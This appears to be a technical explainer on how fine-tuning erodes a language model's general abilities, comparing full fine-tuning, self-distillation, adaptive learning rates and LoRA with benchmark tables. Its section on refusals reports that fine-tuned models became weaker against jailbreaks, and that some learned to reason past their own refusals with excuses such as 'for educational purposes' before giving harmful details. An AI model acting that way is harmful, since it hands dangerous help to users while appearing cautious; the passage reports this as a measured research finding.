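# Preserving a language model's general abilities during fine-tuning: frozen models with added modules compared with direct weight updates

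## What fine-tuning changes, and how lost ability is measured

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model, usually on a modest number of examples from one field, such as law or biology. It is the standard way to make a general model good at a particular job, but it often weakens other abilities. For example, a model fine-tuned on legal questions may answer them better but follow formatting instructions worse than before. Some researchers try to limit this loss by changing the model's own weights more carefully. Others leave the original model, called the backbone, unchanged and put the new knowledge in a separate module.

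### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unhelpful" might be split into "un", "help" and "ful". Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. After "The capital of France is", the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The weights are the numbers the model uses to compute the distribution from the input, and a large model has billions of them.

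Developers set the weights in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text, which gives it most of its general knowledge. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes the usual order as training on example answers, then one or more stages that reward preferred or correct answers, then more revisions as new versions come out. Each round can weaken abilities the model gained in earlier ones. *MemSFT* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who adapt a model to a specialised field normally start from the finished assistant. This puts instruction following and other products of post-training at risk, along with knowledge from pretraining.

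Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is next-token prediction again, now on example answers. For a question x with example answer y, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write the loss as

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss for an example answer is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to lower this sum. The loss depends only on the examples, so if none of them contains French, a change that ruins the model's French does not raise the loss.

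The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. At a learning rate of zero, the weights don't change, so the model neither learns nor forgets. The batch size is the number of examples used in each update, so one pass through 6,400 examples takes 200 updates at a batch size of 32 and 50 at 128.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The problem is much older than language models. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the 1989 experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that brought it to attention. They taught a small neural network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right. Then they taught it the sums that involve a two. Correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget a first list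 of word pairs when they learn a second, but gradually.

French traces the collapse to the network's use of a single set of weights for all its knowledge. This sharing makes such networks useful because it lets them generalise from one case to another, but it also means that weights suited to the new sums replace those suited to the old ones. Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained networks that seemed to have lost everything and found that many recovered the old material very quickly. Later work found deeper forgetting, but a bad score after training does not by itself prove that the knowledge has gone from the weights.

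The catastrophic forgetting reported in 1989 was total erasure, but the term now covers any large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. There is no agreed threshold for "large". Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, reserve "catastrophic" for a score that falls by more than 20% relative to the original model's, while Joshi and colleagues use it for a drop of more than 12 percentage points.

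"Alignment tax" first referred to the general ability a model loses when developers train it to match human preferences, and *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it that way. Wang and colleagues use it for general ability lost through fine-tuning on a specialised field, which need not involve alignment to human preferences. In papers on domain fine-tuning, the term is in practice a synonym for forgetting.

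### Five places to put new knowledge

1. All the weights. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move, and afterwards the original model survives only if somebody kept a copy.
2. A low-rank change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W plus a scaled copy of the product BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a change of rank 8 takes 65,536 trained numbers, against 16.8 million for the full matrix.
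3. Modules inside the network. Small trained layers sit among the frozen ones and alter the signals that pass through.
4. A second model. A separately trained network, the parametric memory, receives the same input as the backbone and computes its own next-token distribution. The program then takes a weighted average of the two. The mixing weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the memory's share, and a small trained network, the router, can set it afresh at every token.
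5. Text. The new knowledge arrives in the prompt, and the unchanged model reads it together with the question. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) that text comes from a fine-tuned version of the same model.

Full fine-tuning is the only one of the five methods that overwrites the original weights, but the other four can still change the model's behaviour.

Adding a module can change a model's behavior even when the original weights are frozen. Suppose a prompt asks for all numbers in words, and the frozen backbone gives "seven" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.3. A memory trained on tables of figures gives them 0.1 and 0.8. With λ at 0.5, the averages are 0.35 for "seven" and 0.55 for "7", so the wrong token becomes the most likely. Wang and colleagues, who propose a design of this kind, acknowledge that applying a memory uniformly at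 every step can disturb the backbone's reasoning and instruction following, so they add a router. The problem is even clearer with LoRA, because the added product is part of the computation of every token. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that models adapted with LoRA still forget.

When the original weights are frozen, removing the module or setting λ to zero restores the original model exactly. This is useful, but it doesn't help a user whose question needs old and new abilities at once. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes such a case, in which a model fails a mathematics problem with a required answer format if it gets either the mathematics or the format wrong. Changing the weights also doesn't always reduce general abilities. Joshi and colleagues found settings at which general scores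 barely changed after full fine-tuning. Whether behaviour has been preserved therefore has to be measured, whether or not the weights were frozen.

### Measuring what a model keeps

The most common way to measure lost ability is to run a set of general benchmarks before and after training and compare the averages. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) define the gain as the increase in accuracy on the new task after training, and the drop as the average decrease in accuracy on the other tasks. A model that goes from 20% to 50% on the new task, and from an average of 80% to 74% on the others, has a gain of 30 points and a drop of 6. The benchmarks should be fixed in advance and lie outside the training task, or the average can make a method look better than it is.

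Three benchmarks come up repeatedly in this field.

IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), tests instruction following with 541 prompts. The prompts are built around 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, a ban on commas or an answer entirely in JSON. Scores are calculated per prompt and per instruction. If a model obeys two of a prompt's three instructions, it scores zero for the prompt and two thirds for the instructions. A looser variant allows small deviations, for example by ignoring asterisks for bold type or an opening line of pleasantries.

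MATH-500 tests mathematical problem solving. Its problems come from the MATH dataset. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced that dataset, which has 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five difficulty levels, each with a final answer that a program can match. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training data and kept the remaining 500 for evaluation, which became MATH-500.

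MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions. It is a cleaned-up sample of an older test, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from law to virology. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had experts recheck 100 questions in each subject, 5,700 in all, and estimated that 6.49% of the original test's questions contain errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

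A stable average on tests like these can hide substantial losses. Thede and colleagues describe an 80-billion-parameter model after training on legal data. Its score on a harder version of MMLU rose by 0.4% and its IFEval score by 0.7%, so those two tests alone would have shown no forgetting, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%.

Even on a single benchmark, a model's score can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. After Kalajdzievski fine-tuned a model, its accuracy on a multiple-choice reasoning test fell from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it chose the same answer as the original model on only 67.2% of the questions. New correct answers nearly offset the new errors in the overall score, but those errors still matter to someone who relies on the model for particular tasks.

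Loss on ordinary text can reveal changes too small for benchmarks to register, and it needs no answer key. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) measures forgetting as the rise in next-token loss on the pretraining data. However, this measure can miss the loss of abilities that came from post-training, which include much of what users value in an assistant. For example, a model could stop obeying word limits but still predict web pages as well as before. Kalajdzievski uses a variant whose target is the token the original model would have predicted, right or wrong, so the score measures how far the fine-tuned model has departed from the original.

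KL divergence carries that idea further by comparing whole distributions. For an original distribution p₀ and a new one p,

KL = Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens y. It is zero when the two are identical. If the original model gave two candidates 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, report that this number, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere. A simple curve through their results accounted for 96% of the variation in a small test network and 71% in language models. If that held generally, it would be very convenient, because nobody can test every old ability.

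The relation between KL divergence and lost ability is probably loose. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 in their own experiments. In one pair of runs, a small Llama model trained on its own filtered answers had a divergence of 39.3 and dropped 34.6 points. When it trained on a larger model's answers, the divergence was higher, at 48.4, but the drop was smaller, at 28.9 points. KL divergence measures how far a model's behaviour has moved, but benchmarks remain the more direct evidence of whether that movement did harm, provided there are enough of them.

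### Why one result per method cannot settle a comparison

Suppose a paper compares two invented methods, A and B, with one run of each. Method A gains 32 points on the new task and loses 12 points of general ability. Method B gains 25 and loses 3. Many readers would conclude that B is the method that preserves ability. Now suppose somebody runs each method at three settings, from gentle to aggressive:

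| General points lost | Gain with method A | Gain with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 28 | 25 |
| 12 | 32 | 29 |

Method A learns more than method B at every level of forgetting. The paper compared an aggressive run of A with a moderate run of B, and the difference in forgetting came from those settings.

The rows of the table give points on a learning-forgetting trade-off curve for each method, which shows the best gain available at each level of lost ability. Shenfeld and colleagues draw such curves by training dozens of models, each with different settings, and discarding any that another model beats on both learning and forgetting. Here one curve lies above the other throughout, so the ranking is clear, but if the curves crossed, the better method would depend on how much lost ability the user could tolerate.

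Joshi and colleagues propose two rules for picking a single model from the curve. The first is to maximise gain minus loss, which selects the middle row of the table for both methods, with a difference of 25 for A and 22 for B. The second is to set a limit on forgetting, say 2 points, and take the largest gain within it. The usual practice of choosing the model that scores highest on the new task would select the bottom row, where A loses 9 more points of general ability for 4 more points of gain.

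Any fine-tuning method can produce no gain and no loss if its learning rate or mixing weight is set to zero. High retention is therefore easy to achieve on its own, and a frozen backbone whose added module hardly ever affects the output will score perfectly on it.

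## Full fine-tuning: why it damages other abilities, and how training settings change the damage

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and the loss it minimises is calculated only on the example answers. Researchers explain the damage to other abilities by how steeply the pretraining loss rises when the weights change, and by how far the model's answers shift from its original ones. Both explanations imply that gentler training, such as with a lower learning rate, does less harm. Most recent experiments support this, but in some, a low learning rate meant the model learned much less of the new task, and in one it led to worse results outside the training task.

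### How steeply the old loss rises

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, approximate the pretraining loss L near the original weights:

L(θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ₀) + gᵀ Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

θ₀ is the list of original weights, and Δθ is the list of changes that fine-tuning makes to them. The gradient g lists the slope of the loss in each weight at θ₀. H, the Hessian matrix, records how those slopes change as the weights move, so a large entry on its diagonal means that the loss curves upward sharply in that weight. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product comes out as a single number.

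By the end of pretraining, the loss has almost stopped falling, so the gradient g is close to zero. The middle term is then negligible, and the damage is about ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ.

Take a model with two weights, a and b. Let H have 200 on its diagonal for a, 2 for b, and zeros elsewhere. The damage is then ½ (200 Δa² + 2 Δb²). Suppose the new task needs only that a + b go up by 0.1. There are many ways to do that:

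| Change in a | Change in b | Rise in pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

All three changes solve the new task equally well. A rise of 1.00 means that the probability the model gives to the right next token falls, on a geometric average, to about 37% of what it was, while a rise of 0.01 means it falls by about 1%. The SFT loss here depends only on a + b, so it doesn't favour the harmless change. Plain gradient descent would move both weights equally, as in the middle row.

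The damage depends on the size of an update as well as its direction. Halving every weight change cuts the damage to a quarter but, when the changes are small, keeps roughly half the gain on the new task. This is the simplest argument for a low learning rate, though taking many more steps can cancel the benefit.

Liu and colleagues found evidence that direction matters in real models too. They pretrained GPT-2-small, an early, small language model, with two different optimizers, AdamW and Muon. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates; AdamW is the usual choice and Muon is newer. They then fine-tuned both models on mathematics, instruction following and code at a range of learning rates, and measured forgetting as the loss on pretraining text. In every case, the optimizer used in pretraining gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. They think this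 is because each optimizer leaves the network with its own pattern of curvature, and updates from the same optimizer fit that pattern. AdamW also performed best on Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with it. On that model, full fine-tuning even beat LoRA once they compared learning rates properly.

Curvature also depends on how long pretraining lasted. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, then added a fixed amount of random noise to their weights. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise damaged the models' predictions on ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage after longer pretraining, and higher rates increased the damage. In the formula, this corresponds to a larger H. In a larger model, OLMo-1B, the effect was enough to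 reverse the benefit of extra pretraining. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3-trillion version before instruction tuning but up to 3% worse after it. Springer and colleagues saw no such reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The formula fits a finished assistant less well than a freshly pretrained model. Post-training has already moved the assistant away from the minimum of the pretraining loss, so g may not be near zero. The pretraining loss can also miss damage to instruction following. KL divergence from the original model avoids both problems. It has its minimum, zero, at the starting weights, so its slope there is always zero. For small changes it is about ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, where the Fisher information matrix F replaces H. Liu and colleagues also use F as a substitute for H, so the two explanations are related.

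### How far the answers move

Shenfeld and colleagues arrived at KL divergence while trying to explain why reinforcement learning seemed to cause less forgetting than SFT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using both methods at many settings. Reinforcement learning raised the new-task scores and left general scores nearly unchanged, although its objective contained no penalty for moving away from the original model. SFT reached similar new-task scores but substantially reduced general abilities, especially in mathematics.

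They needed hundreds of runs to find the cause, so they built a much smaller test. They pretrained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could be fully accurate in many different ways. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. SFT required specific labels, so one version labelled every even image 0 and every odd image 1, while another randomly chose 0 or 4 for each even image and 1 or 5 for each odd one.

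The two SFT versions had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence, both versions and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation. The size of the weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it, and shifts in the network's internal activations accounted for 52% to 55%.

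One of those weaker measures weighted each change by the Fisher matrix for the old task, which makes it similar to ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ. It still accounted for only 58%, which is a problem for the second-order explanation. The most likely reason is that fine-tuning moved the weights beyond the range where the approximation is accurate. The formula helps explain why direction and step size matter, but it does not reliably predict how much a given run will forget.

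The strongest evidence for the KL explanation comes from an attempt to make SFT forget less. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully correct labelling closest to the original network's probabilities. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting, so the outputs the network learned mattered more than the training algorithm.

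### Why training on the model's own answers stays closer

Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just generated, and off-policy when the answers come from another source, as in ordinary SFT.

Suppose the original model answers a question in one of three ways. It gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, a correct answer in its usual wording with probability 0.4, and a correct answer in an unusual wording with probability 0.1. If training keeps only the model's own correct answers, the two correct wordings end up at 0.8 and 0.2. If a dataset contains only the unusual wording, that wording ends up at 1. Both models are now always right, but the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. (In the opposite direction both would be infinite, because the new models never give the wrong answer.)

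Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own answers in this way gives the distribution closest to the model's own among those that are always correct. They extend the argument to a whole course of reinforcement learning, but acknowledge that this proof needs a condition that neural networks do not in general satisfy.

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning can also make wrong answers less likely. To separate this effect from that of training on the model's own answers, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions. The source of the answers made the difference. A simple on-policy method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like full reinforcement learning, while an off-policy method that also used wrong answers behaved much like SFT.

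The relation between divergence and damage is looser in language models than in the small network. One reason to expect exceptions is that Shenfeld and colleagues measure the divergence on prompts from the new task, while the damage happens on other prompts. A change that hardly affects chemistry answers could still worsen answers to other prompts.

If drift is what matters, a method that limits it directly should help even with a fixed dataset. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* with a method called Anchored Learning. They fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way, freeze it, and then move the original model towards it in stages. The target at each stage is a blend of the current model's distribution and the copy's, which limits how far the model can move in one stage. They report that ordinary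 SFT degraded performance by more than 53% on a synthetic mathematics task and a medical-calculation task, and that their method kept the drop under 5%.

This result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, their own analysis shows that perfectly executed stages end at the fine-tuned copy, so the benefit has to come from stopping early or from differences on prompts outside the training set. Second, they chose settings by validation on the target task where they could, which can make ordinary SFT look much worse than it needs to.

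### What happens when researchers tune the learning rate

Joshi and colleagues took a case in which others had reported heavy forgetting after SFT and changed only the learning rate and batch size. In each run, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant for two passes through the data on ToolUse, a task that requires the model to pick the right software tools and fill in their inputs.

| Model | ToolUse | IFEval | Code | MMLU | Average of six general tests |
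|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.2 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 71.8 | 65.0 |
| SFT, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 64 | 67.4 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 70.5 | 54.3 |
| SFT, learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 16 | 66.3 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 71.6 | 63.5 |

The model trained with the gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on ToolUse but kept 9.27 points more of its general abilities. ToolUse has only 97 questions, so the 1.03-point difference amounts to one question. A researcher who chose between the models by ToolUse score alone would have picked the one that lost more of its general abilities.

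The contrast was even larger in a setting from Chen and colleagues, who had trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU questions. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128, SFT gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 on other tests. With a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, it gained 12.1 points and lost none. Reinforcement learning gained 12.0 points and lost 1.2. The SFT run with the higher learning rate and larger batch size did worse on both MMLU and the other tests, so there was no trade-off between the two SFT runs.

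Reinforcement learning sometimes kept its advantage over SFT even when SFT used better settings. When Joshi and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, their improved SFT gained 6.2 points and lost 2.7 to forgetting, while reinforcement learning gained 8.7 and lost 0.1. SFT had lost 24.0 points at the more aggressive setting, so the better settings closed most of the gap in forgetting.

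The learning rate had the largest effect. Across three tasks, raising it improved the new-task score up to a point and increased forgetting throughout. Batch size mattered less. At learning rates too low to cause severe forgetting, a batch size of 16 generally matched or beat larger ones on the new task without extra forgetting, probably because smaller batches allow more updates in the same number of passes through the data. Shortening training did not prevent severe forgetting, because the forgetting began early. A third pass at a low learning rate brought only a small improvement, and the result was still worse than two passes at a higher rate.

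*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general abilities while new-task performance stayed comparable. However, a small rate did not prevent the damage in every case, and none of the remedies tested removed the trade-off completely. Joshi and colleagues also cite *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) as linking both learning and forgetting to the learning rate.

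Shenfeld and colleagues did tune SFT. They tried learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes from 16 to 128, a range that includes the gentle setting in the table. They also repeated the chemistry experiment with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found substantial forgetting at high accuracy in all of them. The two groups' results on chemistry conflict, and nobody has explained why. Joshi and colleagues report a similar discrepancy with a later paper from Shenfeld and colleagues' laboratory. They had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting it attributes to SFT, even when they selected settings for new-task gain alone.

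Developers can't rely on measurements from the training run to detect forgetting, so they have to test the old abilities directly. Joshi and colleagues tracked the loss on the new task and several measures of how far the weights had moved, and found no noticeable difference between runs with severe forgetting and runs without it. A few tests can be enough: on ToolUse and a bar-exam task, three tests (MMLU, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts) led to the same choice of settings as their full suite of nine.

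### SFT against self-distillation

That later paper, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a way to get on-policy training from an ordinary set of example answers. SDFT uses the model in two roles. The student sees only the question x and writes its own answer ŷ. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the same model that also sees the example answer y* in its prompt. Training then moves the student's next-token distribution towards the teacher's at every position in the student's answer:

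loss = Σₜ KL( teacher(· | x, y*, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁) ‖ student(· | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁) )

For example, the student might start a chemistry solution in its usual style and be heading for a wrong step. The teacher has access to the correct solution, so it gives a better continuation from that point. The student learns the correction without having to adopt the example's style and wording. SDFT takes more computation than SFT because the student has to write out an answer to every training question. Joshi and colleagues estimate that it takes 1.9 times as much.

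They compared the two methods on the Qwen2.5-7B assistant, using chemistry questions (Science), ToolUse and questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, part of the licensing test for American lawyers. For each method, they chose the setting with the highest gain minus loss on validation data, except on ToolUse, which was too small to split. The general suite now had nine parts, including two safety tests.

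| Task | SFT: gain | SFT: general loss | SDFT: gain | SDFT: general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| ToolUse | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT and SDFT performed similarly on Science and ToolUse. On the bar exam, SDFT learned more and forgot about half as much, and careful tuning of SFT did not close the gap. When general abilities were allowed to fall by at most 3 points, SFT could gain only 7.3 points on the bar exam, while SDFT gained 18.5. With a 2-point limit, the gains were close again, at 7.3 for SFT and 8.6 for SDFT, because neither method could learn much without exceeding the limit. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on the bar exam, but both methods lost less general ability.

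SDFT was also less sensitive than SFT to poorly chosen settings. Its forgetting went from mild to severe over a wider range of learning rates, and beyond that range it usually lost less general ability than SFT. The choice of model still mattered. On the bar exam, choosing the SDFT model with the best new-task score added 0.1 points of gain on the new task but 3.1 points of loss in general ability.

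On-policy training is not necessary for learning with little forgetting, since plain SFT achieved this on two of the three tasks. It does seem to help when the new task requires a larger change. The bar-exam result also shows that one well-tuned success with SFT doesn't generalize to every field. With the same model and the same search over settings, the loss of general ability at the chosen setting was seven times as large for the bar exam as for Science.

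### When a small learning rate costs too much

Fine-tuning on new facts is more likely to damage a model's other abilities than fine-tuning on new skills. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on profiles of 200 invented authors. Pretraining could not have made these facts likely, so the model starts with a high loss on the tokens it needs to learn. They also trained models on chemistry questions and on instruction following in Galician, a language with little pretraining text.

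Their own method, FINCH, sets the learning rate afresh at every step. The rate is a base value divided by the square root of the recent training loss, up to a fixed maximum. When the loss is 4, the program divides the base rate by 2. When the loss has fallen to 0.25, it divides by 0.5, so the rate is four times as high. The idea comes from a proof that the forgetting in one step is at most roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

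| Method | Invented facts: score | General change | Chemistry: score | General change | Galician: score | General change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5 | 0 | 29.2 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| SFT, rate chosen for new-task score | 83.5 | −9.6 | 62.5 | −10.9 | 89.0 | −14.3 |
| SFT, small fixed rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 56.7 | +0.6 | 77.5 | −0.7 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 65.0 | −1.6 | 90.0 | −2.4 |

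The Galician score is how often a judging model rated the new model's Galician above the original's, adjusted for ties. On invented facts, the small fixed learning rate kept the general abilities but gained only 12.3 points, against 30 for ordinary SFT. On chemistry it kept most of the gain, as Joshi and colleagues also found on questions from the same source. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost only 3 points on Galician by using the small rate, but about 14 on invented facts.

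The comparison puts the small learning rate at some disadvantage. Prashant and colleagues chose it as the highest rate that kept the average drop in general ability under 2 points on validation tests, but chose the other methods' settings by new-task score alone. They do not show the rates in between, which might have offered a tolerable compromise. Still, FINCH learned far more of the facts with about the same drop in general ability, so a better schedule for full fine-tuning exists in this setting. They have tested FINCH only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

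The FINCH paper also criticises the theory behind the small fixed learning rate in Lin and colleagues, on the grounds that a smaller rate needs more steps, so limiting the harm per step need not lower the total harm. The objection is fair, but the FINCH paper's own limit on total forgetting also grows with the number of steps, so the case for FINCH rests on the experiments rather than the proof.

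A low learning rate can also do harm if training stops too soon. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model started at 64.2% on IFEval. After one pass through the data (80 updates) at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, it scored lower than that. At a smaller rate, the results outside mathematics were weaker still. After eight passes at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the model reached 68.9%.

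Early in training, the models wrote very long responses and kept exploring unproductive paths, and their scores on many tests fell. Later, the responses became shorter and the scores recovered. This pattern suggests that a single pass at a low learning rate may end before the scores recover. However, scores fell broadly, even in mathematics, when the models were trained for 16 passes at a constant rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, double the earlier rate.

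This result is compatible with the advice to use a low rate on a finished assistant. Ren and colleagues started from models that had not been through instruction tuning, so their IFEval scores partly measure an ability the models were still acquiring. The recovery also depended on the model and the data. A 20-billion-parameter InternLM model ended below its starting IFEval score after the same eight passes, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed small gains or losses on every test. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with short human-written solutions of mixed quality, the 14-billion-parameter model's IFEval score ended at 52.8%. Whether a learning rate is gentle or harsh depends on the length of the training, the data and the model.

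### Which abilities fall first

Scores usually fall more on tests that require the model to write an answer than on multiple-choice tests. In the ToolUse table above, the harsher setting lowered the IFEval score by 33 points and the code score by 17, but MMLU by only 1. At the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests with written answers and by 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests.

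On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, so the model only has to rank the right one highest. On IFEval, the model has to generate hundreds of tokens while following every instruction, so a shift in style can be enough to fail. After Prashant and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model on invented facts, its average IFEval response shrank from 1,721 characters to 572. A model that has learned to answer briefly will miss a minimum word count even if it still interprets the instruction correctly.

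Scores on knowledge tests can also fall sharply. In that same run, the model lost 19.6 points on MMLU and 9.4 on IFEval, although IFEval usually falls more. It also lost 13.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. Its stated confidence became a less reliable indicator of whether its answers were right, and FINCH reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

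The averages in the SDFT comparison obscure some large losses. The well-tuned SFT model for Science lost only 1.4 points on average, but its IFEval score fell by 9.0, which a gain of 5.8 on code partly offset. SDFT lost 15.6 points on IFEval in the same comparison. In the bar exam comparison, SFT lowered the mathematics score by 19 points and SDFT by only 2, but both lowered IFEval by about 23. Someone who needs a legal assistant that follows formatting instructions would gain little from SDFT's better average.

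### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Fine-tuning on harmless material can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Joshi and colleagues included two tests of this in their suite. WildJailbreak contains prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing, and WildGuardTest measures whether it refuses harmful requests. A higher score is better on both. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter models in the SDFT comparison, at settings chosen with general abilities in mind:

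| Model | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.5 | 77.2 |
| Science, SFT | 18.0 | 75.1 |
| Science, SDFT | 13.4 | 73.0 |
| ToolUse, SFT | 17.6 | 73.8 |
| ToolUse, SDFT | 15.8 | 74.3 |
| Bar exam, SFT | 10.7 | 65.2 |
| Bar exam, SDFT | 11.8 | 70.9 |

Every fine-tuned model was less safe than the original on both tests, even though the training data consisted of chemistry, tool calls and law. Training on the bar exam removed about half of the models' resistance to jailbreaks, which was already weak. On-policy training did not reliably prevent this. SDFT did worse than SFT on both tests after training on Science, but better on both after the bar exam. The 14-billion-parameter model started with a higher WildJailbreak score, 32.8, but bar-exam training also cut it by about half, to 15.2 with SFT and 16.7 with SDFT.

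The form of the training answers matters as well as their subject. Ren and colleagues trained models on the same mathematics problems and solutions, either with long reasoning or without it, then measured how often the models gave harmful help on a set of dangerous requests. The rate rose substantially in all three models trained with the reasoning, and much less in those trained without it.

Before training, the models often refused a harmful request in a sentence or two. Afterwards, they would begin with a warning, reason their way to a justification such as "for educational purposes", and then supply the details. A simple text search found such justifications in 6% of the original model's responses, 31% after training without the reasoning and 67% after training with it. Ren and colleagues suggest that the training teaches a general habit of persisting until the model overcomes an obstacle,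 and that the model comes to treat its own refusal as another obstacle. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why the same training improved the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning and instruction following while making it less safe.

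## Low-rank adaptation: a small change that still alters every answer

LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning and leaves the original weights intact, but it still causes a model to forget some of its other abilities because the added numbers take part in the calculation of every token. Experiments in 2024 suggested that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. Later work that tried more learning rates found a smaller difference and, in some settings, more forgetting with LoRA.

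### How LoRA works

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers, x, by a weight matrix, W. LoRA trains only the thin matrices A and B, and the layer computes

output = Wx + (α/r) BAx

Here r is the rank and α is a constant that the user picks. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, the layer works as follows:

1. It multiplies x by W, as before.
2. It multiplies x by A, which turns the 4,096 numbers in x into 8.
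3. It multiplies those 8 numbers by B, which turns them back into 4,096.
4. It scales the result by α/r and adds it to Wx.

A and B have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 entries each, which makes 65,536 in all, or 1/256 of the number in W. Training with LoRA needs less memory because the program computes and stores gradients only for A and B.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original.

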